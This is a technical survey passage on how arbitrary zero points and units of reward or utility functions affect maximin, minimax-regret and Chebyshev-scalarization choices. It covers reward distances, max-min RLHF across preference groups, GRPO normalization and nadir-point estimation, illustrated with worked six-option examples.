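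Shaping each hypothesis's reward function with its own optimal value function V* gives another representative, in which the best policy has value zero. This representative doesn't meet the STARC definition, which requires the canonical form to be linear in the reward. V* isn't linear because the best policy for −R is the worst for R, so negating R doesn't generally negate V*. Minimax regret uses this representative, so the STARC theorems don't cover the form it relies on.

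Incomplete data can also prevent EPIC from fully removing potential shaping. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, while an agent that moves one cell at a time makes fewer than 400 of them. If S and S′ have different distributions, EPIC leaves a residue of γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)] in each reward. A constant residue doesn't affect a correlation, but at γ = 0.99 a residue of 0.05 would shift a maximin agent's scores by 5. Nyanhongo and colleagues add further averages to the canonical form to handle sparse data. They reject STARC's value functions because these can take as much computation as the policy training that such distances are supposed to avoid.

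### The norm as a unit

Skalse and colleagues allow any norm in the second step. One is max J − min J, which gives the same unit as range normalization. Others measure the size of the rewards on individual transitions. All the resulting STARC distances agree up to constant factors, which is enough for a bound on regret with an unspecified constant, but a worst-case choice can depend on those factors.

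Their example for one-off choices shows this. They set the utility of one option to 0 and divide by the square root of the sum of squared utilities. With S as the zero option, this divisor is 16.8 for u1 and 7.9 for u2. B's lowest normalized utility is 0.126 and C's is 0.119, so maximin selects B. If we keep S at 0 but divide by the range instead, maximin selects C.

Skalse and colleagues argue for normalizing by the range because a loss of a given size matters more if it is most of what the agent could have gained or lost. This is a reason to judge losses under one reward function by its range. It doesn't follow that losing the whole range of u1 is as bad as losing the whole range of u2.

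The choice of unit also matters in recent work on learning several rewards. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves that rewards learned from preferences preserve the best policies for an equally weighted sum. For other weights, its guarantee with three objectives allows an error proportional to the largest range of any objective. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) avoids choosing a zero or a unit by comparing only how reward functions rank distributions over trajectories. This can show whether a reward function matches a person's preferences, but not whether B's score under u1 is higher than A's under u2, which is a comparison maximin requires.

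### Worst-case choice with bounded rewards

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply a worst-case rule directly to the set of reward functions that fit the data. For planning, they measure a policy's loss by its regret, so the rule is minimax regret. They object that earlier work by Skalse and colleagues on undetectable changes shows only whether the remaining candidates are equivalent for a task, not how much loss would result from choosing the wrong one.

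Lazzati and Metelli's reward functions all give between 0 and 1 at each step, which keeps regrets finite and gives them a common unit. If the set contains a hypothesis at several scales, the largest copy that fits the bounds has the largest regrets, so it determines the hypothesis's maximum regret. In a single choice, that copy assigns 0 to the worst option and 1 to the best. The rule is then range-normalized minimax regret, which selects B in the six-option example.

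In a task with many steps, the bounds apply to each reward, not the total. Over 100 steps, total reward can have a range of 100 under a hypothesis where every action matters, but at most 1 under a hypothesis where only the last action matters. The agent will mostly guard against bad outcomes under the first hypothesis, even though the data may provide no evidence about which hypothesis has more at stake.

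Lazzati and Metelli also consider an agent that must report a single reward function. The robust choice minimizes the greatest distance to any candidate, and it need not be a candidate itself. If the only candidates are u1 and u2 and distance is measured in a straight line, the robust choice is their average. An agent that plans with this average selects A, while minimax regret over the two candidates selects B. Choosing a different single reward function doesn't solve the problem in general. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that one reward function can express an objective over several only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum of them. Maximin generally does not amount to a weighted sum, so an agent that uses it has to keep its hypotheses separate and decide how to compare them.

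## Scales of learned reward models in max-min training

Some methods for training language models keep value hypotheses separate. Developers fit one reward function to each group of people and train the model to maximize the lowest group reward. These methods are a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The comparisons do not determine the zero of each reward function, and its unit depends on how consistently people choose.

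### What pairwise choices reveal

Let x be a prompt, and let y and y′ be two answers to it. A reward model r usually follows the Bradley-Terry formula,

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns a reward gap of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 into 0.73 and a gap of 3 into 0.95. The developer adjusts r until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

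Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every answer to a prompt x doesn't change the difference between any two answers' rewards, so the fit stays the same. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

The unit comes from how often people agree with the ranking. If people prefer y with probability p, the fitted gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose that a group has the utility function u, and that its members choose y over y′ with probability σ(k·(u(y) − u(y′))), where k measures how consistently they follow their values. The fitted reward is then

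r(x, y) = k·u(y) + c(x),

which is a positive affine transformation of u for each prompt. Take two groups that both value a good answer 3 units more than a bad one. If k is 1 in the first group, its members choose the good answer 95% of the time and the fitted gap is 3. If k is 1/3 in the second, they choose it 73% of the time and the fitted gap is 1. The values are the same, but the second group's rewards are compressed.

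The comparisons determine only the product of k and u, so a large fitted gap may come from people who care a great deal but choose carelessly, or from people who care less but choose carefully.

Other kinds of noise distort rewards in ways that multiplying by a single factor can't undo. If a random 20% of labels are flipped, no fitted gap can exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. A true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.57, and a gap of 5 shrinks to 1.36. If the labels have no noise and people always choose the better answer, larger gaps always improve the fit, so the unit depends on when training stops and on any limits the developer places on the rewards.

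Fitting one reward model to everyone doesn't solve the problem. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of users prefer an answer to a fixed alternative by 1, and the other 30% prefer the alternative by M. If M is 10, average utility favours the alternative by 2.3. But users choose the answer at least 51% of the time, however large M is, so the fitted model ranks it higher. The fit gives little weight to users who almost always choose the same way. Aouad and colleagues fix the scale by assuming that all users have the same noise and that one "outside option" is worth 0 to everyone. If S were that option in the six-option example, maximin would select C, as it does with a status quo baseline.

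### Which group binds

Suppose the six options are answers to one prompt, and u1 and u2 are the values of two groups, with k = 1 for group 1 and k = 0.4 for group 2. When one answer is better than another by 2, members of group 1 choose it 88% of the time and members of group 2 choose it 69% of the time. The table shows the fitted rewards if both constants happen to be 0, and the lowest rewards if group 2's constant is 3 instead.

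| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest reward | Lowest reward, 3 added to group 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| B | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| S | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

If the groups were equally consistent, maximin and minimax regret would both select B. With group 2's noise, maximin instead selects C, group 2's favourite, and minimax regret selects A, group 1's favourite. A constant of 3 then changes maximin's selection from C to A, although a constant of 0 would fit the data equally well.

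A language model samples its answers, so it can also mix A and C. With both constants at 0, the mixture with the highest minimum gives A a probability of 0.53 if the groups are equally consistent, but only 0.19 if group 2 has k = 0.4.

The effect of these constants also depends on whether training averages rewards over prompts before or after taking the minimum across groups. If it averages first, only the average of each group's constants affects which group has the lowest reward. If it takes the minimum separately for each answer, the constant for every prompt matters, and the group with the lowest reward can change from one prompt to the next for reasons unrelated to anyone's values.

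### MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, introduced the method that later work builds on:

1. Sort the people who compared answers into groups, either from known memberships or by clustering their choices.
2. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry reward model r_g to each group g.
3. Train the language model's policy π to maximize

min_g E[r_g(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

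where KL measures how far π has moved from a reference model π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. The penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group binds. It does restrain training more when the binding group's rewards are compressed, because halving a group's rewards has the same effect on the best policy for that group as doubling β.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, with preferences about sentiment and conciseness, and on the larger Tulu2-7B. *MPO* (2025) relates the method to training on a weighted sum of rewards. The lowest group reward equals the lowest weighted average over all possible weights, so max-min training in effect sets the weights as it runs.

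A small group may provide too few comparisons to train a good reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the GPT-2 experiment and found that the minority had to make up about 20% of the population before its results came close to the majority's. Their method adds a layer trained on everyone's comparisons, followed by a separate output for each group. They tested it on three tasks with simulated groups: film reviews, school mathematics and dialogue. In film reviews, the majority wanted short text, and the minority gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In school mathematics, both groups gave 20% weight to correctness, but otherwise the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score on these two tasks.

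| Task | Minority share | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF | Max-min on true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.808 |
| Film reviews | 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.808 |
| Mathematics | 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.415 |
| Mathematics | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.415 |

The shared layer helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics it did slightly worse than MaxMin-RLHF once the minority reached 15%.

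Mukherjee and colleagues do not describe putting the learned group rewards on a common scale before taking the minimum. The true scores are easier to compare because the researchers built them from normalized measures. But the answer with the higher true score is always labelled as preferred, so the labels contain no noise that would fix the unit of the learned rewards. Differences in scale, as well as poor estimates, could therefore account for some of the remaining gap to training on true scores.

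One of their theoretical results also depends on where the zero of each group's reward scale is set. It states that the group with the lowest reward under the max-min policy is the group with the highest entropy, meaning that a model trained for that group alone would spread its answers most widely. This can't be true if any constant can be added to each group's rewards. Adding 100 to one group's rewards doesn't change how a model trained for that group would answer, but it can stop the group from having the lowest reward. The proof drops a term that differs between groups, which is valid only if someone has chosen each group's constant to make the terms equal. Their bound on the number of comparisons needed for max-min training relies on this result.

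The problem also appears in Mukherjee and colleagues' dialogue experiment. The majority gives 70% weight to harmlessness and 30% to helpfulness, while the minority cares only about helpfulness, and two pretrained reward models supply the scores. They call the majority the lower-reward group because its average score is negative and the minority's is positive. Their reported numbers don't show this pattern consistently, since training on the true scores gives the majority 0.442 and the minority 0.032. Even if they did, the signs couldn't show which group is worse off, because adding 1 to every harmlessness score would raise the majority's average by 0.7 and leave the minority's unchanged.

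### Estimation error and differences of value

Mukherjee and colleagues use two minimums. The inner minimum is the lowest value, for each group, among the reward functions that fit that group's comparisons reasonably well. It guards against estimation error. The outer minimum selects the group with the lowest reward, which guards against neglecting that group's values. Collecting more comparisons narrows the range of plausible reward functions for each group but doesn't remove disagreement between groups.

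The width of a confidence range is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If each range depends only on a group's own data, a group with a hundredth as many comparisons as another has a range about ten times as wide. This lowers its cautious reward estimate, so max-min training may treat it as the worst-off group because the developer knows little about it, not because the model serves it badly. SharedRep-RLHF avoids this by subtracting the same uncertainty penalty from every group's reward.

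Another way to guard against estimation error is to fit an ensemble of reward models to the same comparisons and use the lowest reward any of them gives. But each model has its own arbitrary constants. Suppose one model gives two answers rewards of 2 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Each answer's lowest reward is then 0, so they tie. Adding 1 to the second model's rewards makes the first answer win, while subtracting 2 instead makes the second answer win. The developer therefore has to give the models a common zero before taking the minimum, even though they all describe the same people.

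Prediction accuracy can show estimation error without a common scale, because it depends only on which answer each model ranks higher. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups and compared one pooled reward model with separate models for clusters of raters. Separate models raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. They did not maximize the lowest reward, but scale would have mattered if they had, because two of the groups were 85% consistent and the third was 80% consistent. For a typical pair of answers, these rates correspond to reward gaps of 1.73 and 1.39, so the third group's gap would be about a fifth smaller even if its raters cared just as much.

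### Bounded scores

Rewards seem easier to compare when they all run from 0 to 1. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) uses such rewards in federated training, where each group keeps its preference data private. A central server sends the model's answers to every group, and each group returns scores that measure how closely the model's predicted survey responses match the group's. For every group, a score of 1 means a perfect match.

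The server keeps a running average h_g of each group's scores and gives the group a weight proportional to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1). If two groups have averages of 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88. The server then combines the scores using a formula that includes these weights, or takes a plain average if the groups' scores are already nearly equal. Srewa and colleagues tested this method on three small language models, using surveys of different countries and of demographic groups in the United States. The method improved the worst group's alignment by up to 28% compared with averaging, and in most configurations it gave higher overall alignment than using only the lowest score.

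The method still depends on where each group's scores lie between 0 and 1. Adding 0.1 to all of one group's scores would divide its weight relative to the others by 2.7. Equal bounds also don't guarantee equal ranges in practice. Cosine similarity, one of the measures that Srewa and colleagues use, can fall to 0 for a group that unanimously gives one of two answers, but never falls below 0.71 for a group that is evenly split. The unanimous group can therefore get much lower scores, and a rule based on the lowest score will respond to it more often.

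Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare the model with the best fixed lottery over answers for each group. A group's *distortion* is the average utility it would get from that lottery divided by the average utility it gets from the model, so a distortion of 1 means that the model does as well as the lottery. All users have utilities between 0 and 1 and the same k.

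Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), does not fit a reward model. It uses the comparisons to find a policy that no fixed lottery beats by much, on average, within any group. The policy can give different answers to different groups, and the groups may overlap. With enough comparisons, each group's distortion is at most

(k/2)·(e^k + 1)/(e^k − 1),

which is 1.31 for k = 2 and 5.0 for k = 10. The bound gets worse as people choose more consistently, because choices that always follow utility reveal only the order of the answers and not the strength of the preference. When almost all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1 whatever k is. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion was 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback, which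 looks for one lottery that no other lottery beats across the whole population.

Dividing by a group's best result removes the dependence on the unit but not on the zero point, as does dividing each utility function by its highest score. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that 0 and 1 mean the same for every user. Using the same k for every group is also a substantive assumption, since it means interpreting any difference in consistency between groups as a difference in how much they care.

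### Normalizing before the minimum

Subtracting the average reward of a reference model's answers to the same prompt removes c(x), because the constant raises both terms equally. The reference model is then a baseline with an average reward of 0 for every group. If the reference model gives each of the six answers with equal probability, maximin selects A unless group 2's k is more than 3.3 times group 1's. Mukherjee and colleagues mention earlier work that subtracts a fixed reference from the answers' features, but they omit this step for simplicity because their results hold either way. In max-min training, though, the subtraction shifts each group's rewards by a different amount, so it can change which group has the lowest reward.

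Dividing by the standard deviation removes k as well. A common training method, GRPO, already uses both steps. As *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out, it samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward, and divides by their standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). Leaving that constant aside, the result is

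(u(y) − ū)/s,

where ū and s are the mean and standard deviation of u over the sampled answers. Both c(x) and k cancel, as in any normalization that meets the two conditions on z_i and s_i. With all six answers in the sample, the results are the standard scores from the section on variance, and maximin selects A whatever the groups' values of k.

Normalization helps only if it comes before the choice of group. SharedRep-RLHF finds the group with the lowest average reward and then runs GRPO on that group's rewards, so GRPO's normalization comes too late to correct the choice. Normalizing first on the current model's answers doesn't work either if training then compares group averages, because every group's average becomes 0. The mean and standard deviation should come from a fixed set of answers, such as the reference model's, so that the averages can show which group has gained least.

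Experiments with several rewards show how much scale can matter. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a reward between 0 and 1, based on voting among a model's answers, with a reward for the model's certainty. Without separate normalization, the certainty reward had about ten times as much influence on the training updates as the voting reward, and accuracy fell. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a Bradley-Terry reward for image quality with a checklist that scores each item 0 or 1. Training an image generator on either reward alone lowered the other, but normalizing them separately before combining them improved both. Both experiments use weighted sums, so they are only indirect evidence about taking a minimum.

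Separate normalization is a problem even for weighted sums, because it overrides any weights that were chosen deliberately. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report on an agent that carries out tasks on mobile phones, argues that dividing each part of a reward by its own standard deviation changes the parts' effective weights and can change the ranking of trajectories, the agent's recorded attempts at a task. In the six-option example, such a division moves the highest total from A to C (see the section on variance).

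Normalizing the combined reward avoids this but can magnify trivial differences. The phone agent's reward for an easy task is 1 for success minus a small weight, say 0.1, times the cost of the attempt. If every attempt succeeds, only cost varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.1. Small differences in cost then affect training as much as the difference between success and failure does on harder tasks. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* limits this by setting a minimum for the divisor. If costs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.02, and a minimum divisor of 0.4 gives the normalized rewards a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 1.

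In max-min training, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the preferences of a group that is almost indifferent between the answers, as range normalization does. A minimum divisor would prevent this, but setting one requires a unit that already has a meaning, as success and failure do for the phone agent. With learned group rewards, a minimum divisor would also leave a careless group's rewards compressed, because comparisons alone can't distinguish a group that chooses carelessly from one with weak preferences.

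## Ideal and nadir points in Chebyshev scalarization

Engineers often have several goals measured in unrelated units, such as minimizing both a car's weight (in kilograms) and its cost (in euros). *Multi-objective optimization* is the study of such problems, and its methods apply to value hypotheses if we treat each hypothesis as an objective. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other option dominates it, and the scores of all the Pareto-optimal options form the *Pareto front*. In the six-option example, A, B and C are Pareto-optimal.

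*Scalarization* combines the objectives into a single number for each option. A weighted sum is the simplest kind, but it can miss Pareto-optimal options. B never has the highest weighted sum, which is why MEC doesn't select it at any credence. *Weighted Chebyshev scalarization* (often spelled Tchebycheff) can reach B. It selects the option a that minimizes

max_i w_i·(z*_i − f_i(a)),

where f_i(a) is the option's score on objective i, w_i is a weight, and z*_i is the best available score on that objective. As in bargaining theory, these best scores form the ideal point. It is (10, 10) in the example, and no single option reaches it.

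### Minimax regret with a particular unit

When each objective f_i is a value hypothesis, z*_i − f_i(a) is the regret of option a under hypothesis i. Weighted Chebyshev scalarization is therefore minimax regret in which the weight w_i sets the unit of regret under hypothesis i to 1/w_i.

A common choice is w_i = 1/(z*_i − n_i), where n_i is the worst score on objective i among the Pareto-optimal options. These worst scores form the *nadir point*. In the example, the nadir point is (2, 3), with the 2 from C and the 3 from A, so the units are 8 for u1 and 7 for u2.

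| Option | Regret under u1, divided by 8 | Regret under u2, divided by 7 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| D | 0.125 | 1.429 | 1.429 |
| E | 0.125 | 1.286 | 1.286 |

The rule selects B. The ideal and nadir points change with the utilities as the conditions on z_i and s_i require, so doubling u2 or adding 5 to it does not change the selection. *A Review of Nadir Point Estimation Procedures Using Evolutionary Approaches* (Deb and Miettinen, 2009) mentions a related procedure, the guess method, which maximizes the smallest weighted distance above the nadir point. With these weights, it also selects B.

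When there are only two hypotheses, the unit is the loss under one hypothesis if the other decides alone. The loss from choosing B is 75% of that unit under u1 and 86% under u2.

The best option under each hypothesis scores exactly 1, so any other Pareto-optimal option beats both of them, however poor it is. If B's scores fell from 4 and 4 to 2.1 and 3.1, B would still win, with a score of 0.99. Sprumont's worry about very poor compromises therefore applies here too. An agent that may randomize does much better with an even chance of A or C, which scores 0.5. This lottery is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with the nadir as the disagreement point.

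### What moves the nadir

Deleting D and E doesn't affect this rule, because the nadir is computed without dominated options. The same deletion makes range-normalized maximin switch to C.

But the nadir can jump when a dominated option improves slightly. Suppose D's value under u1 rises from 9 to 10.1. D is now the best option under u1, so it is Pareto-optimal, and its value of 0 under u2 becomes the nadir of u2. The units change to 8.1 and 10. A then scores 0.7 and B scores 0.753, so the rule selects A. Plain minimax regret still selects B, whose largest regret is 6.1, compared with 7 for A. The change in units therefore causes the switch, even though D scores 1 and cannot be selected.

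Zheng and Wang (2024), in *Boundary Decomposition for Nadir Objective Vector Estimation*, exclude such options by letting the user set a limit μ on how much of one objective it is reasonable to give up for one unit of another. Choosing the improved D over A gains 0.1 under u1 and loses 3 under u2, a ratio of 30 to 1. A limit of 20 would exclude D and return the nadir to (2, 3).

For value hypotheses, this limit assumes part of what the normalization is supposed to supply. If we divide u2 by 10, the ratio falls to 3 to 1 and D passes the test. Zheng and Wang normalize the objectives before applying the limit, but normalizing them already requires an estimate of the nadir.

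Adding a hypothesis can also move the nadirs of the others. Suppose u3 gives 10 to D (which keeps its original scores of 9 under u1 and 0 under u2), 9 to A and B, 5 to C, and 0 to S and E. D is now Pareto-optimal because it is the best option under u3, so the nadir of u2 falls to 0 again. A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.75, so the rule selects A. The new hypothesis changes the choice only by making D Pareto-optimal, since A and B are both close to the best under u3 and their regrets under u3 don't determine their scores.

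### Finding the nadir

The ideal point is fairly easy to find because it only requires optimizing one objective at a time. With two objectives, the same solutions also give the nadir point. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) proves that each objective's nadir value is its value at the Pareto-optimal solution that is best for the other objective, provided that such solutions exist.

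A *payoff table* applies the same idea to more objectives. The engineer finds the best solution for each objective, lists that solution's values on all the objectives, and takes the worst value in each column. Deb and Miettinen give an example in which this goes wrong, with three objectives where lower values are better.

| Pareto-optimal solution | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
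| Best for objective 1 | −2 | 0 | −18 |
| Best for objective 2 | 0 | −3.1 | −14.25 |
| Best for objective 3 | 5 | 2.2 | −55 |
| Best for none of them | −1 | 4.6 | −25 |

The payoff table contains only the first three rows, so it gives objective 2 a nadir value of 2.2 instead of the true 4.6. The unit for that objective is then 5.3 instead of 7.7, so every shortfall on it counts 45% too much.

Payoff tables can also give a nadir that is too low. If D scored exactly 10 under u1, it would tie with A for the best score, and listing D instead of A would put the nadir of u2 at 0 instead of 3. *Multi-Objective Channel Allocation in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2020) avoids this by breaking ties on the next objective, which would pick A.

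No such repair is enough with three or more objectives. *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part* (2018) points out that each nadir value depends on all the objectives, because together they determine which solutions are Pareto-optimal. The worst value on one objective may therefore belong to a solution that isn't best on any objective, as in the last row above.

Deb and Miettinen compare three search strategies for estimating the nadir point. One maps the whole Pareto front, another maps only its edges by optimizing the objectives in pairs, and their own finds only the extreme points and refines them with a local search. In a linear problem with three objectives, the true nadir value of objective 1 is −3.64.

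| Search target | Estimate | Solutions evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Whole front | −5.06 | 120,000 |
| Edges | −4.36 | 360,000 |
| Extreme points | −3.64 | 6,904 |

Zheng and Wang's method also searches directly for the extreme points. To find the nadir value of objective i, it gives that objective a weight of zero and solves a Chebyshev problem for the others, with a small extra term that keeps the solution Pareto-optimal. An outer search then varies the weights on the other objectives until objective i is as bad as possible. With two objectives there is only one other weight, so the outer search has nothing to vary, which also explains why that case is easy.

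They compared their method with two others on 28 test problems. One of these takes the worst values in a population of candidate solutions, and the other solves a separate problem to find each extreme point. An error of 1 on an objective means the estimate is off by that objective's whole range on the front.

| Problem | Objectives | Worst in population | Separate problems | Zheng and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
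| TN1 | 3 | 2.23 | 0.203 | below 0.001 |
| TN1 | 8 | 12.7 | 0.168 | 0.022 |
| IMOP4 | 3 | below 0.001 | 0.748 | below 0.001 |
| MP-DMP | 5 | 0.357 | 0.767 | 0.013 |
| ML-DMP | 3 | 80.8 | 0.007 | 0.016 |

Their method was more accurate than the population method on 27 problems and more accurate than the separate-problems method on 26. It used between 180,000 and 480,000 evaluations per run, which may be too many if each one requires training a policy. Exact methods exist only for problems with discrete options, and they are slow on large ones. The six-option example is small enough that we can list its Pareto-optimal options by hand.

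### The utopian point and the augmented form

Many versions of the rule replace the ideal point with a *utopian point* slightly beyond it. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning with several objectives, defines this point using the best value of each objective and a small constant τ.

The extra distance keeps every shortfall above zero, so an engineer can aim at any Pareto-optimal option a by setting w_i = 1/(z_i − f_i(a)), where z is the utopian point. All of a's weighted shortfalls then equal 1, and another option's largest weighted shortfall can be 1 or less only if that option is at least as good as a on every objective. If z were the ideal point instead, aiming at A would require dividing by zero.

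The constant must be small compared with the units. With the nadir weights from the example, moving the reference point from (10, 10) to (19, 19) makes the rule select C, because the extra 9 adds more to the weighted shortfalls under u2 than to those under u1.

Another refinement deals with ties. Suppose the menu also includes G, which scores 3.5 under u1 and 4 under u2. B is better under u1 and equal under u2, yet both have a largest weighted regret of 0.857. G is *weakly* Pareto-optimal, meaning that no option beats it under every hypothesis at once. The *augmented* form breaks the tie by adding a small multiple ρ of the sum of the weighted shortfalls:

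max_i w_i·(z_i − f_i(a)) + ρ·Σ_i w_i·(z_i − f_i(a)).

The sum is 1.61 for B and 1.67 for G, so B wins. Deb and Miettinen set ρ to 0.00001. A large ρ would make the rule more like a weighted sum, and in the example A and C overtake B once ρ is above 0.24. Leximin also picks B over G and has no such parameter.

### Normalization in evolutionary algorithms

Evolutionary algorithms search for many Pareto-optimal solutions at once. They keep a population of candidates, alter and combine them to make new ones, and discard the worse ones. Decomposition-based algorithms such as MOEA/D use evenly spaced weight vectors and search for the best solution for each. NSGA-III uses evenly spaced reference directions in a similar way.

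Evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spread solutions if the objectives have different scales. In the six-option example, we can vary the weight on u1 from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, give the rest to u2, and count how many of the 11 weightings select each option.

| Scores | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| u2 multiplied by ten | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| u2 multiplied by ten, then both normalized by ideal and nadir | 5 | 1 | 5 |

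*A Survey of Normalization Methods in Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (He, Ishibuchi and colleagues, 2021) shows the same effect in MOEA/D. The test problem, WFG4, has three objectives with ranges of 2, 4 and 6. Many of the solutions gathered near one corner of the front when the objectives weren't normalized, but normalization spread the solutions evenly across it.

Normalization made the results worse on DTLZ3, a problem whose objectives already have equal ranges. The algorithm has to estimate the nadir from its current population, and early estimates are often poor. He and colleagues explain that a wrong scale misdirects the search, which makes the next estimate worse. One cause of poor estimates is candidates that are nearly the best on some objectives and terrible on others, since few other candidates dominate them. In the six-option example, a search that had not yet found A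 would treat E as Pareto-optimal and put the nadir of u2 at 1.

An estimated range can also be far too small. If the undominated candidates found so far differ by only 0.01 on an objective, a candidate that is worse by 0.9 is 90 units away after normalization. Programmers often add a constant to the divisor to prevent this, but like the minimum divisor for rewards, the constant needs a meaningful unit.

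*Investigating Normalization in Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* (2023) found a similar pattern in R-NSGA-II, which searches near a user-supplied point. The version without normalization did best in most cases when the objectives had nearly equal scales, but it did worst on four rescaled problems, regardless of the number of evaluations.

NSGA-III estimates its scale in several steps, which *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* (2024) sets out:

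1. Update the best value found so far on each objective.
2. Find an extreme point for each objective.
3. Pass a plane through the extreme points, and take the places where it crosses the axes as the nadir.
4. If the extreme points don't determine a plane, or a crossing is implausible, use the worst values among the undominated candidates.
5. If the resulting range is still too small on some objective, include dominated candidates as well.

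The fallback matters in practice. *Evolving Multimodal Robot Behavior via Many Stepping Stones* (2018) notes that the original description of NSGA-III didn't say what to do when the crossings are undefined, and its experiments ended up using the population's minimum and maximum throughout. He et al. report that a small difference in normalization between two implementations of NSGA-III led to a vast difference in performance. *On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization* (2026) still divides by the gap between estimated ideal and nadir values.

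### Smooth versions and reinforcement learning

The maximum in the Chebyshev formula is awkward for gradient-based training, because it has a kink wherever two objectives have the same weighted shortfall. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) replaces it with

μ·log Σ_i exp(w_i·(z_i − f_i(a))/μ),

where μ is now a smoothing parameter. With m objectives, this exceeds the largest weighted shortfall by at most μ·log m, so a small μ gives nearly the same rule. A large μ gives nearly a weighted sum. With the ideal point and the nadir weights from the example, the smooth rule selects B if μ is below about 0.29, while A and C tie for first place if it is above. For a worst-case agent, smoothing is therefore more than a numerical convenience, because it also sets how cautious the agent is.

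The theory for reinforcement learning is now fairly strong. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, varying the weights in the smooth rule finds every Pareto-optimal policy and excludes those that are only weakly Pareto-optimal. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses the smooth rule to train one policy that takes the weights as an input. Each set of positive weights produces a unique list of returns, and every Pareto-optimal list comes from some weights. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends full coverage to agents that are allowed to run only safe policies, even during training.

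The reference point is still hard to set in practice, because an agent doesn't know the best attainable returns before it has learned to attain them. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for allocating resources, therefore uses a moving estimate. Smooth Chebyshev was the most robust of the scalarizations it tested on fronts that weighted sums cover badly. A moving estimate can still mislead a worst-case agent. If the agent hasn't yet found C, the best score it knows under u2 is 4, so A seems to fall short by only 1.

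*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) normalizes each return by the lowest and highest values seen during training, then fixes the utopian point above 1. The lowest value may come from a dominated policy, so this is range normalization over the policies the agent has tried. With equal weights and little smoothing, an agent that has tried A, B, C and D divides by ranges of 8 and 10 and prefers A. Once it has also tried S, both ranges are 10 and it prefers B.

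Smooth Chebyshev scalarization doesn't always do better than a weighted sum. On a simulated running robot with two objectives, *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a hypervolume of 1.24 × 10⁸ for weighted sums and 1.00 × 10⁸ for smooth Chebyshev. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores the policies dominate. The result is weak evidence about worst-case rules for two reasons. The formula as printed approximates the largest weighted gain over a reference point, while a worst-case rule would use the smallest. It also applies to the reward at each step instead of the total.

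### One scaling or many

Engineers usually want the whole front, so that a person can compare the trade-offs and choose. The scale then affects only how efficiently the search covers the front. Multiplying u2 by ten changes the weights at which A, B and C appear, but each still appears for some weights, so the person sees the same three options.

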